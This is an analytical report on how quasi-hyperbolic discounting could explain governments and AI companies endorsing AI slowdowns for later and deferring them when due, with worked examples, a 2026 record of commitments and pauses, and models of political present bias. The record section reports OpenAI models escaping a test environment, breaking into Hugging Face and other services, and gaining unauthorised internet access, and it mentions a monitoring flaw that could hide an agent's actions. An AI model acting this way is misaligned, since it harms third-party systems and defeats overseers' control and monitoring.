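# Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals over deferred AI pauses

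## What is a deferred AI pause, and what does the beta-delta model say about it?

A deferred AI pause is a slowdown or halt in the development of advanced AI that a government or company endorses for a later date or level of AI capability, but not for now. Supporters usually have in mind some point at which AI will be dangerous enough to justify going slower. When that point arrives, they or their successors may carry out the plan or put it off. Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting is economists' standard model of people who accept an unpleasant task in the future but decline it in the present. Economists have used it to study saving, addiction and unfinished work, and it offers one explanation of why a sincere plan to slow AI might not be carried out when the time comes.

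### Pauses, slowdowns and thresholds

Proposals to restrain AI differ in how much they would stop. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled an AI laboratory under regulation and distinguished two kinds of pause by how the laboratory uses its compute (chips and data centres). In one, all compute serves customers and none goes to research. In the other, the laboratory stops research on stronger models and moves the freed compute into safety research. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, favours a slowdown, which is milder because work on stronger models continues at a lower rate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research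 group, wants a slowdown long enough to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). All of these give up something soon for safety later, so "slowdown" can refer to any of them in an analysis of discounting.

A deferred pause also needs a trigger, usually a stated threshold of AI capability or risk at which a slowdown should begin. AI companies already use thresholds for lesser measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes it, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified levels. Such frameworks respond to a model's capabilities, not to when a company deploys it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. A threshold is harder to work with than a calendar date because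 nobody knows a system's capabilities before training it, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may recognise a threshold only after AI has passed it.

A planner can have good reasons to schedule a pause for later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended for many settings of his models that developers move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. In Gan's model, safety research done later may be more productive, but waiting leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. The puzzle arises when the date comes and the planner no longer wants to pause, even though the reasons for pausing then still hold.

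### Why the cost comes first

A company that moves chips out of capability research loses revenue and better products almost immediately, and a government that orders the move has to answer for the lost growth that same year. Most of the benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe from models that do not exist yet.

Gan's model illustrates how heavily the losses from a pause can fall in the early years. In it, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. Under one policy, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path, but later, and spends any spare compute on more safety work. Customers lose all of the value of its services over the first two years but only 13 percent over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from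 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work as intended. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so the pattern over time is more useful than the levels.

Some of a pause's benefit is immediate. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having existing models in use, and a pause removes the training danger while it lasts. We can subtract that benefit from the immediate loss, but the remainder is still a loss now in exchange for protection later.

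### Discounting that never reverses a plan

Economists compare payoffs at different dates by discounting them, which means giving later payoffs less weight. In exponential discounting, the textbook method, each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff one period away counts for 0.9 of its value and a payoff two periods away for 0.81. Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1937. *Temptation* (2024) states that a person who discounts this way makes consistent choices over time, as long as their tastes stay the same.

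Suppose a slowdown costs 10 on the day it begins and brings a benefit of 14 one period later. A planner T periods beforehand values it at δ^T × (−10 + 14δ). The term in brackets does not depend on T. The factor δ^T shrinks as T grows if δ is below 1, but it is always positive, so it can never turn a gain into a loss. With δ at 1, the slowdown is worth +4 from every date. With δ at 0.9, it is worth +2.6 on the day it begins and about +2.3 one period earlier.

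An exponential planner who endorses the slowdown in advance will therefore carry it out unless the costs or benefits change. The planner would drop it if new evidence showed that the danger is smaller, so that the benefit fell from 14 to 9, or if AI became more lucrative in the meantime, so that the cost rose to 15. The second case is close to the worry in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a forum post arguing that the economic incentive to continue will make a late pause hard.

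### The beta-delta formula

The beta-delta model adds one number to exponential discounting. The planner at date t values a stream of payoffs u as

U(t) = u(t) + β × [δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

The new term, β (beta), multiplies every future payoff once, however far away it is. The weights therefore run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. In an example from Collins's textbook chapter *Present bias*, β is 0.75 and δ is 0.9, so the weights start at 1, 0.675 and about 0.61. The first period of delay reduces a payoff's value by nearly a third, and each later period reduces the remaining value by a tenth. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. When β equals 1, the formula becomes exponential discounting.

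The extra weight always falls on the present, so it moves forward as time passes. *Doing It Now or Later*, on the economics teaching site Living Economics, gives the everyday example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Asked on 1 February, virtually everyone picks the seven hours. When 1 April comes, most put the work off. In February both options are multiplied by β, which cancels, so seven hours is better than eight. On 1 April the seven hours count in full and the eight hours count as 8β, so with δ = 1, anyone whose β is below 0.875 will wait. In *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2001) describe the same attitude towards saving as "I want to save, just not right now".

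No published model appears to apply this formula to an AI pause. The existing formal work on pauses mostly concerns rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long an agreement between a leader and a follower can last, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when a frontrunner and a laggard would each choose a moratorium. Gan assumes that the regulator commits to its rule in advance, which present bias would make doubtful. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, wrote about the changing preferences of an AI system. Harstad and Kessler, in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, modelled policymakers who want future environmental policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption once in office. The Substack writer Evie has blamed hyperbolic discounting for weak oversight at AI companies, but without a model.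 This report therefore combines established ideas to apply beta-delta discounting to AI pauses. The 10 and the 14, and the values of β and δ used with them below, are illustrations that nobody has estimated.

### One slowdown, seen from two dates

A planner with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1 faces the same slowdown, which has a cost of 10 and a benefit of 14 one period later. Before the start date, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so the planner multiplies both by 0.6. The slowdown is worth 0.6 × (14 − 10) = +2.4, and the planner endorses it. On the start date, the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still one period away. The slowdown is now worth −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6, so the planner declines it.

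| When the planner looks | β = 1 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods before | +4 | +2.4 |
| One period before | +4 | +2.4 |
| On the day | +4 | −1.6 |

The danger, the cost and the planner's formula are the same across the rows. This is a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the planner prefers the slowdown while it lies ahead and rejects it when its date arrives. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) gives an equivalent description, in which a present-biased planner multiplies whatever happens today by 1/β. On the day, the cost of 10 feels like 16.7, which is more than the benefit of 14.

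The general condition takes two lines. Write c for the cost and b for the benefit. In advance, the planner endorses the slowdown if c is less than δb, since the factor β cancels. On the day, the planner declines it if c is greater than βδb. A reversal therefore happens when

βδb < c < δb

In the example, the reversal occurs at any cost between 8.4 and 14. If the slowdown costs less than 8.4, the planner carries it out despite the bias, and if it costs more than 14, the planner never endorses it, so there is no plan to abandon. With the payoffs held fixed, the reversal requires a β below 10/14, or about 0.71. A planner with a β of 0.8 would go ahead, at a value of +1.2.

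This condition limits what present bias can explain. With β at 0.6, present bias overturns a slowdown only if the planner thinks the benefit is between 1 and about 1.67 times the cost. Many people who argue for slowing AI think the ratio is far higher. A planner who believed a pause was worth a hundred times its cost would need a β below 0.01 to put it off, and few would call that an ordinary degree of bias. If such a planner does put off a slowdown, either they don't really hold that belief or something other than present bias is the cause. Present bias is a more plausible explanation when the planner sees a real but modest net gain, for example because the slowdown seems unlikely to avert a catastrophe.

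The result also depends on what counts as the present. If a government thinks in terms of office, and a slowdown would pay off within the same term, the cost and benefit both fall in the present and no reversal occurs. Spreading out the cost can also prevent a reversal. For example, if the slowdown costs 5 in each of two periods and yields a benefit of 14 in the next, its value in the first period is −5 + 0.6 × (14 − 5) = +0.4, so the planner starts. In the second period its value is −5 + 0.6 × 14 = +3.4, so the planner finishes. In this model, a gradual slowdown can go ahead where a sudden halt with the same total cost would not.

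### What the planner expects of itself

Robert Strotz wrote in 1955 about people whose plans change as time passes, and *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) credits him with two remedies. A person can bind herself in advance, or foresee what she will later do and choose the best plan she will actually follow. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the beta-delta weights in 1968 to model generations that care about their descendants but care more about themselves. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied the weights to a single consumer and showed that she has a motive to constrain her own future choices.

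The version with generations often fits AI policy better, because the official who faces the threshold may not be the one who promised to act on it. Krusell and colleagues point out that the same mathematics covers both cases. The formula does not explain why a government would have a β below 1, which is a question about politics as much as psychology.

What a planner does about the problem depends on the β that it expects its future self, or its successor, to have. Economists write this expectation as β̂ (beta-hat). *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) carries the resulting types over from consumers to policymakers:

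- A naive planner expects no present bias in future, so β̂ is 1 while the true β is lower.
- A sophisticated planner foresees the bias exactly, so β̂ equals β.
- A partially naive planner knows of the bias but underestimates it, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

In the running example, the planner predicts its decision on the day by calculating −10 + 14β̂. The naive planner gets +4 and announces the slowdown in good faith. The sophisticated planner gets −1.6 and knows that it won't follow through on an announcement unless something binds it to do so. A partially naive planner expects to follow through only if β̂ is above about 0.71. With β̂ at 0.8, the forecast is +1.2, so the planner expects to slow down, as the naive one does. With β̂ at 0.7, the forecast is −0.2, so the planner foresees the failure even though it underrates its own bias. Partial self-knowledge therefore changes behaviour in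 this example only if it brings β̂ below the threshold.

When the date arrives, the slowdown is worth −1.6 to every planner, including those who foresaw this, and none of them goes ahead. Only a planner who foresees the failure has a reason to guard against it beforehand. After the failure, a naive planner may set a new date and believe in that one too. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that when a task has an immediate cost, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people, and that sophistication reduces procrastination.

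### Whose valuation counts

Whether the deferral is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it, usually the long-run view, which sets β to 1 and leaves δ unchanged. On that view, the slowdown in the example is worth +4, so abandoning it loses 4. The long-run view removes only the extra weight on the present, so a δ below 1 still gives distant benefits less weight.

Today's planner can object that this settles the matter by fiat. The cost falls today and she has to impose it, so it is not obvious why the opinion of an earlier planner, for whom the cost was still distant, should overrule hers. She isn't being illogical either, since, as Miller and Yampolskiy observe, time-consistent discounting does not follow from the assumptions of rationality. The objection is stronger in politics, because a newly elected government has at least as good a mandate as the government that made the promise.

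One common reply appeals to agreement across dates. The planner at every earlier date favours the slowdown, and so does the planner one period later, who receives the benefit. Only the planner on the day objects, and she objects only to slowing down on her own date. She would endorse an identical slowdown for next year. This suggests that her refusal does not express a settled judgment about slowdowns. But the planners who agree do not bear the burden, so counting their votes is not a neutral procedure. The slowdown also does not satisfy a rule that nobody be made worse off, since carrying it out leaves the planner of the day worse off by 1.6 on her own valuation.

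Another reply treats present bias as an error. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns AI systems that act on people's behalf, counts time inconsistency among the ways people may be irrational and suggests that an adviser might be right to correct it. This is persuasive when the person would accept the correction on reflection, as a smoker who wants to quit might. The argument is less clearly true of a government that defends its delay in public.

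Even if one accepts the long-run view, a present-biased authority does not necessarily correct present bias. Krusell and colleagues studied an economy in which households and the government are both present-biased and the government cannot commit to its future policy. Welfare was strictly lower under the government's plan than under the market. This result concerns saving and depends on how prices respond to it, so it does not carry over directly to AI.

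They also found that β sometimes cannot be inferred from behaviour. In their economy, households with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95 save exactly as households with no present bias and a δ of about 0.92 would. The long-run view would still judge the two cases differently. Knowing how much a government does for the future is therefore not enough to apply that view to it. One also needs evidence of a reversal, in which officials endorsed a slowdown in advance and dropped it when it was due to start, even though its costs and benefits were still what they had expected.

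## Which promises to slow AI have been put off, and which were kept?

Few AI promises since 2023 ended in a clear preference reversal. Governments have postponed rules that would have cost industry money, but most of those rules would not have slowed the development of stronger models. Two companies stopped some training in 2026, but neither had publicly committed to stopping at that point. The record is still useful if we track what each party promised, for when, and what reason it gave for any change.

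### Calls for a slowdown, and when they would bind

The best-known call to slow AI was a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The letter was not binding, and no major laboratory stopped. Most signatories did not run a laboratory, so this outcome doesn't show that they changed their minds.

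In 2026 some AI company leaders began to endorse slowing down, though their companies would bear the cost. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that companies first admit independent safety evaluators, that AI companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards, and that countries eventually reach global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Anthropic could carry out only the first step alone. It promised evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judged that the companies had only partly kept this promise, because full access would expose intellectual property and is expensive and annoying to provide.

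In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with President Trump to adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and does not include a slowdown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves.

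In October more than two dozen researchers published a much stricter proposal. They wanted manufacturers to replace chips that can train new frontier models with chips that can only run existing ones. The researchers told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. It would begin only after governments had forced this change, and no government has adopted the plan.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei proposed a federal law built on five principles. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Pacing the frontier would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The speed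 limit would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. The law would bind no one until Congress passed it. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

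The November essay also contained a promise to stop altogether. After restating his opposition to a general pause, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and added "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is a deferred pause triggered by a change in the company's own opinion, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the moment had arrived. thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why Anthropic would notice if the belief became false, or why it would then stop.

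### Government rules that slipped

The European Union had the clearest date. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, six days before the deadline, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and toys. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of EU governments, legislators gave this part of the package top priority because the original date was near.

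According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to the lateness of both the national authorities that enforce the rules and the harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) noted that there was also talk of simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness around the Omnibus. She thinks the Act regulates too much, but she also thought the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

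A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems that public authorities use are treated separately. The postponement can therefore also let makers avoid the duties for systems they release in the meantime, unless they later redesign them significantly. Legislators fixed the new dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards, so late standards alone will not produce another extension.

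Other parts of the Act stayed on schedule, including the rules for general-purpose models, which are the closest to frontier AI. Providers of these models have had duties since August 2025, with extra obligations for the largest models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems designed to generate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The EU case is therefore an example of a government deferring a costly safety measure just before it was due, but not of one deferring a slowdown of AI development.

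The United Kingdom made a looser promise, with no deadline. In July 2024, the new Labour government used the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, to promise to seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had first held back to align with the Trump administration and later wanted a broader bill. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and that month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. More than two years have passed since the speech, but because the promise had no deadline, the government did not break it on any particular day.

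In a smaller American case, in May 2026, the White House postponed a ceremony at which Trump was to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Zougla, a Greek news site, credited Axios with the news and described a voluntary framework under which AI developers would work with the government. It gave no reason for the delay and no new date. Signing the order on time would not have required any company to slow down, since companies could choose whether to take part.

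### Thresholds promised in Seoul, and the pledge Anthropic dropped

Some promises concern what a party will do once AI reaches a threshold, so they come closer to a deferred pause. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Most of the largest developers published a framework, but some signatories missed the deadline.

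At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the Paris summit. The closing statement in Paris set none. The governments had not promised to slow AI development at those thresholds, but a pause that depends on a threshold cannot begin until the threshold is set, so missing the date also delayed any such pause.

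Anthropic had gone further than the Seoul text before the summit. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that it wanted to avoid slowing its development.

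Of these cases, this one comes closest to an abandoned pause, because Anthropic had promised to stop under a stated condition and then withdrew the promise. But it had not publicly paused training under the pledge before it changed the policy, and it did not announce that the condition had been met. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the pause came due, whereas the planner in the running example keeps endorsing the slowdown until the day it is due. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same, and says it "never has to be kept" because some rival will always refuse.

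### Pauses that companies carried out

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the first stop followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately halted the use of frontier models on its research computers for any task that could run code or reach the internet, then restored a restricted version. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework,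 which sets out its risk levels and safeguards.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the August pause, including smaller training runs and evaluations. The company moved safety research into the new secure environments before other work. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI described the changes as costly, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. During the pause it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI presented this as an extension of the framework, but the company was revising its thresholds and safeguards just as one of its models approached the highest threshold.

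The second stop began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and they found several ways to do so. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, had found other flaws in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified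 the fixes.

Between those dates, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Halting a release delays revenue but does not stop a laboratory from training its next model.

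Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in a post at the end of August. Its larger step was to delay pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces an essay passage in which the delay is six weeks or more and the reason given is a higher standard of safety, not an incident. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, according to UA.News, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Some smaller-scale research continues, which recovers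 part of the lost time. If Amodei is not satisfied with security by January, the company will wait longer.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two other updated models on 9 November, so it kept releasing the products that bring in revenue now. The company has also held back the general release of some newer models, and it reported costly delays as a result. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a frontier model to improve later models, but it exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and it decides which projects qualify.

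Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the six-week delay, because nobody outside saw the original start date. But the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches, although hostile to the announcement, takes this as good evidence that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus doesn't rule out another possibility, raised by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, that the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and be presenting a natural gap as restraint.

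These pauses show that a company will sometimes accept an immediate loss for safety. They are weaker evidence of whether it will keep a promise to do so later, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses while they were under way or after they had ended. Anthropic's case is also a reason not to read too much into formal commitments, since it delayed a major training run without waiting for its rivals nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. Its January decision will be a better test than the delay, because this time it has announced its intentions in advance.

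### A refusal is not a reversal

Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because he feared the United States would lose ground to China, Homeland Security Newswire reports. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Nautilus says the American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists Washington's reluctance among the main obstacles to a slowdown, alongside competition and geopolitics.

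None of this is a preference reversal, because a reversal requires an earlier endorsement. Suppose the slowdown in the running example meant giving up 15 instead of 10. A planner with a β of 0.6 would value it at 0.6 × (14 − 15) = −0.6 beforehand and at −15 + 0.6 × 14 = −6.6 on the day, and so would refuse at both dates. A planner with no present bias would also refuse, valuing it at −1 throughout.

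A present-biased planner who faces the original cost of 10 would also refuse to slow down today, while sincerely agreeing to do so next year. To tell this planner apart from someone who opposes any slowdown, we need to know what the person thinks of a later one. Trump's "never", taken literally, rules out later slowdowns too. Amodei, by contrast, has endorsed slowing down and his company has begun to do it, so Anthropic could still reverse itself.

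The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Unannounced" means that the company had not promised the pause publicly in advance.

| Type | Commitment or action | Due | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | EU: duties for high-risk AI | 2 August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 and August 2028 | Late standards and authorities |
| Government | UK: bill on the most powerful models | No date | Not introduced | Alignment with the US, then a broader bill |
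| Government | Seoul ministers: shared risk thresholds | February 2025 | None set in Paris | None stated in Paris |
| Government | US: order on AI and cybersecurity | May 2026 | Signing postponed | None reported |
| Government | US: slowdown of AI | Never promised | Refused | Competition with China |
| Company | Seoul signatories: safety frameworks | February 2025 | Most large developers published, some signatories late | Varied |
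| Company | Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | When the condition is met | Dropped in February 2026 | Competition |
| Company | Anthropic and OpenAI: evaluators with employee-like access | From September 2026 | Partly kept, according to thezvi | Intellectual property, cost |
| Company | OpenAI: reinforcement-learning pause | Unannounced | Two weeks, largest run held until 28 August | Hugging Face incident, Astra's capabilities |
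| Company | OpenAI: second training pause | Unannounced | 11 days, to 1 October | Model gained internet access |
| Company | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Company | Anthropic: delay of next pretraining run | Unannounced | At least six weeks, to January | Security and alignment |

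## Why would a government be present-biased at all?

A government's tendency to weigh the present more heavily than the future needs a different explanation from a person's habit of putting off unpleasant tasks. Economists sometimes assume this bias without explaining it. Bergmann and Moretti, in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, start from a present-biased government and ask which deficit rules suit it. Others have derived the bias from ordinary features of politics, such as elections that a party may lose and ministers who disagree. Most of these derivations work even if every politician's own preferences are consistent over time.

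### Short horizons and present bias

People often complain that governments think only as far as the next election. In the beta-delta model, that describes a low δ, which leads to different behaviour from a low β. Suppose a government has no present bias but a δ of 0.6. On the day, it values the slowdown in the running example at −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6, as the present-biased planner does. One period earlier, it discounts that total by 0.6 to about −1, so it rejects the slowdown at both dates.

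| When the government looks | Short horizon (δ = 0.6, β = 1) | Present bias (δ = 1, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods before | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| One period before | −1.0 | +2.4 |
| On the day | −1.6 | −1.6 |

A short-sighted government and a present-biased one look the same on the day a pause is due, but the short-sighted one never wanted the pause, so it has no plan to abandon. A short horizon can therefore explain why a government refuses a pause outright, but not why it sincerely endorses one and later defers it.

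Furusawa and Lai (2013) make the same distinction in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*. They argue that a merely myopic government either carries out a costly policy immediately and in full or puts it off indefinitely, whereas a present-biased ruling party may want a future government to act even though it does not want to act now.

The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a short-sighted government might announce a slowdown it doesn't want in order to please voters who want one. Its record would then look like a preference reversal, so the test works only if the government sincerely endorsed the slowdown.

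### Parties that may lose office

Harstad and Kessler, studying environmental treaties, derived β from the chance of losing power. In their model, a party cares about pollution equally whether or not it governs, but a dollar is worth more to it in power because the governing party spends the budget on its own priorities.

Their formula follows in a few steps. Suppose a slowdown of size a takes a²/2 dollars out of the budget. Each dollar is worth s to the party in office and s − D to a party out of office, so D is the extra value of a dollar to whoever governs. (Harstad and Kessler write b for s, but b already stands for the benefit here.) Carrying out the slowdown today costs the ruling party (s/2)a², so s also sets how steeply the cost rises with the slowdown's size. If the party has a probability p of holding office at a later date, it expects the same slowdown at that date to cost it

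p × (s/2)a² + (1 − p) × ((s − D)/2)a² = ((s − (1 − p)D)/2)a²

Dividing this by today's cost gives

β = [s − (1 − p)D] / s

If s is 10, D is 8 and the party has an even chance of holding office (p = 0.5), β is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6, the value in the running example. If p falls to 0.25, β falls to 0.4. If the party is certain to stay in power, or if it values money equally in and out of office, β is 1 and the bias disappears. Harstad and Kessler interpret D as a measure of political polarisation, or of corruption.

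In this model, delay reduces only the cost the party expects to bear. The harm from pollution counts in full whoever governs, so Harstad and Kessler divide it by β to make the party's preferences fit the standard formula. The running example needs the same adjustment, so a benefit of 14 in the formula is worth 8.4 to the party. In advance, the party expects to bear a cost of 6, for a gain of 2.4. On the day, it must bear the full 10 and loses 1.6. It values safety the same at both dates, but it prefers a later slowdown because its opponents may have to bear the cost. If its chance of holding office later were above 80 percent, it would expect a cost of more than 8.4 and would not endorse the slowdown even in advance.

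The earlier gain of 2.4 is the long-run value of +4 multiplied by β, so in this model the slowdowns that are worthwhile on the long-run view are the same ones a party would approve before knowing who will hold office. An incumbent can still object that she bears the burden, but her objection depends on her having won the election, and her rivals would make the same objection if they had won.

Furusawa and Lai derive present bias in a similar way. In their model, two parties compete for office. The ruling party puts a weight of 1 on the country's net benefit in each term, while the opposition puts a smaller weight, α, because good times help a ruling party carry out its other policies and build political capital. If a party has the same chance p of governing in every future term, it weighs all future payoffs by p + (1 − p)α. With p at 0.5 and α at 0.2, that is again 0.6. The two formulas are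 the same if α equals 1 − D/s.

They differ in what the party discounts, which matters for AI. In Furusawa and Lai's model, the ruling party undervalues the future benefit because it may be in opposition when the benefit arrives. That is reasonable for a new railway but much less so for avoiding a catastrophe that would kill the opposition too. In that case α should be close to 1, and most of the bias goes away. Harstad and Kessler's version survives this objection because its bias comes from who bears the cost. But it applies only if the cost falls on something a party values more in office, such as tax revenue or, perhaps, credit for economic growth. If AI companies' shareholders bore most of the cost of a slowdown, D would be small and so would the bias.

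The timing of turnover also matters. Furusawa and Lai give incumbents an advantage at the next election, which fades over time. Suppose each party, once in office, has a 75 percent chance of re-election, and α is still 0.2. A ruling party's chance of being in office is then 75 percent after one election, 62.5 percent after two, and close to 50 percent in the long run. Its weights on future terms are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, falling towards 0.6. It now values the slowdown at −10 + 0.8 × 14 = +1.2 on the day, and goes ahead. In this example, whether the party reverses its decision depends more on its risk of losing the next election than on how often power changes hands over decades.

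Furusawa and Lai also work out what the two parties do when each can wait for the other. They consider a policy with a single upfront cost and a benefit of 1 in every term from then on. If δ is 0.9, the benefits add up to 10, so the policy is worth having at any cost below that. If the opposition puts no weight on the benefits and each party always has an even chance of winning, both parties act at once when the policy costs less than about 1.8. Between 1.8 and 5.5, each party would act if it thought the other never would, but prefers to leave the job to its rival, so the policy may be late. Above 5.5, neither party ever acts, even though both would like some later government to do it. These results apply to a policy that a government must carry out all at once. If the work can be split, each party may complete a fraction whenever it governs.

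A dominant party has less reason to wait. If one party had an 80 percent chance of winning every election, it would adopt the same policy at a cost of up to 8.2. The weaker party would become more reluctant, and in its rare terms in office would put off anything that cost more than about 1.2. Furusawa and Lai offer China's rapid construction of high-speed railways as an example of what a dominant party can do. This is an anecdote, as they acknowledge, and China differs from two-party democracies in many other ways. If the theory is right, the Chinese government should have little present bias from turnover.

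Voters can reduce the problem by rewarding a party that acts. When Furusawa and Lai let a party improve its future election chances by carrying out the policy, both parties generally became more willing to act. The one exception was a dominant party that waited because its rival had become more eager to act.

### Voters who change their minds

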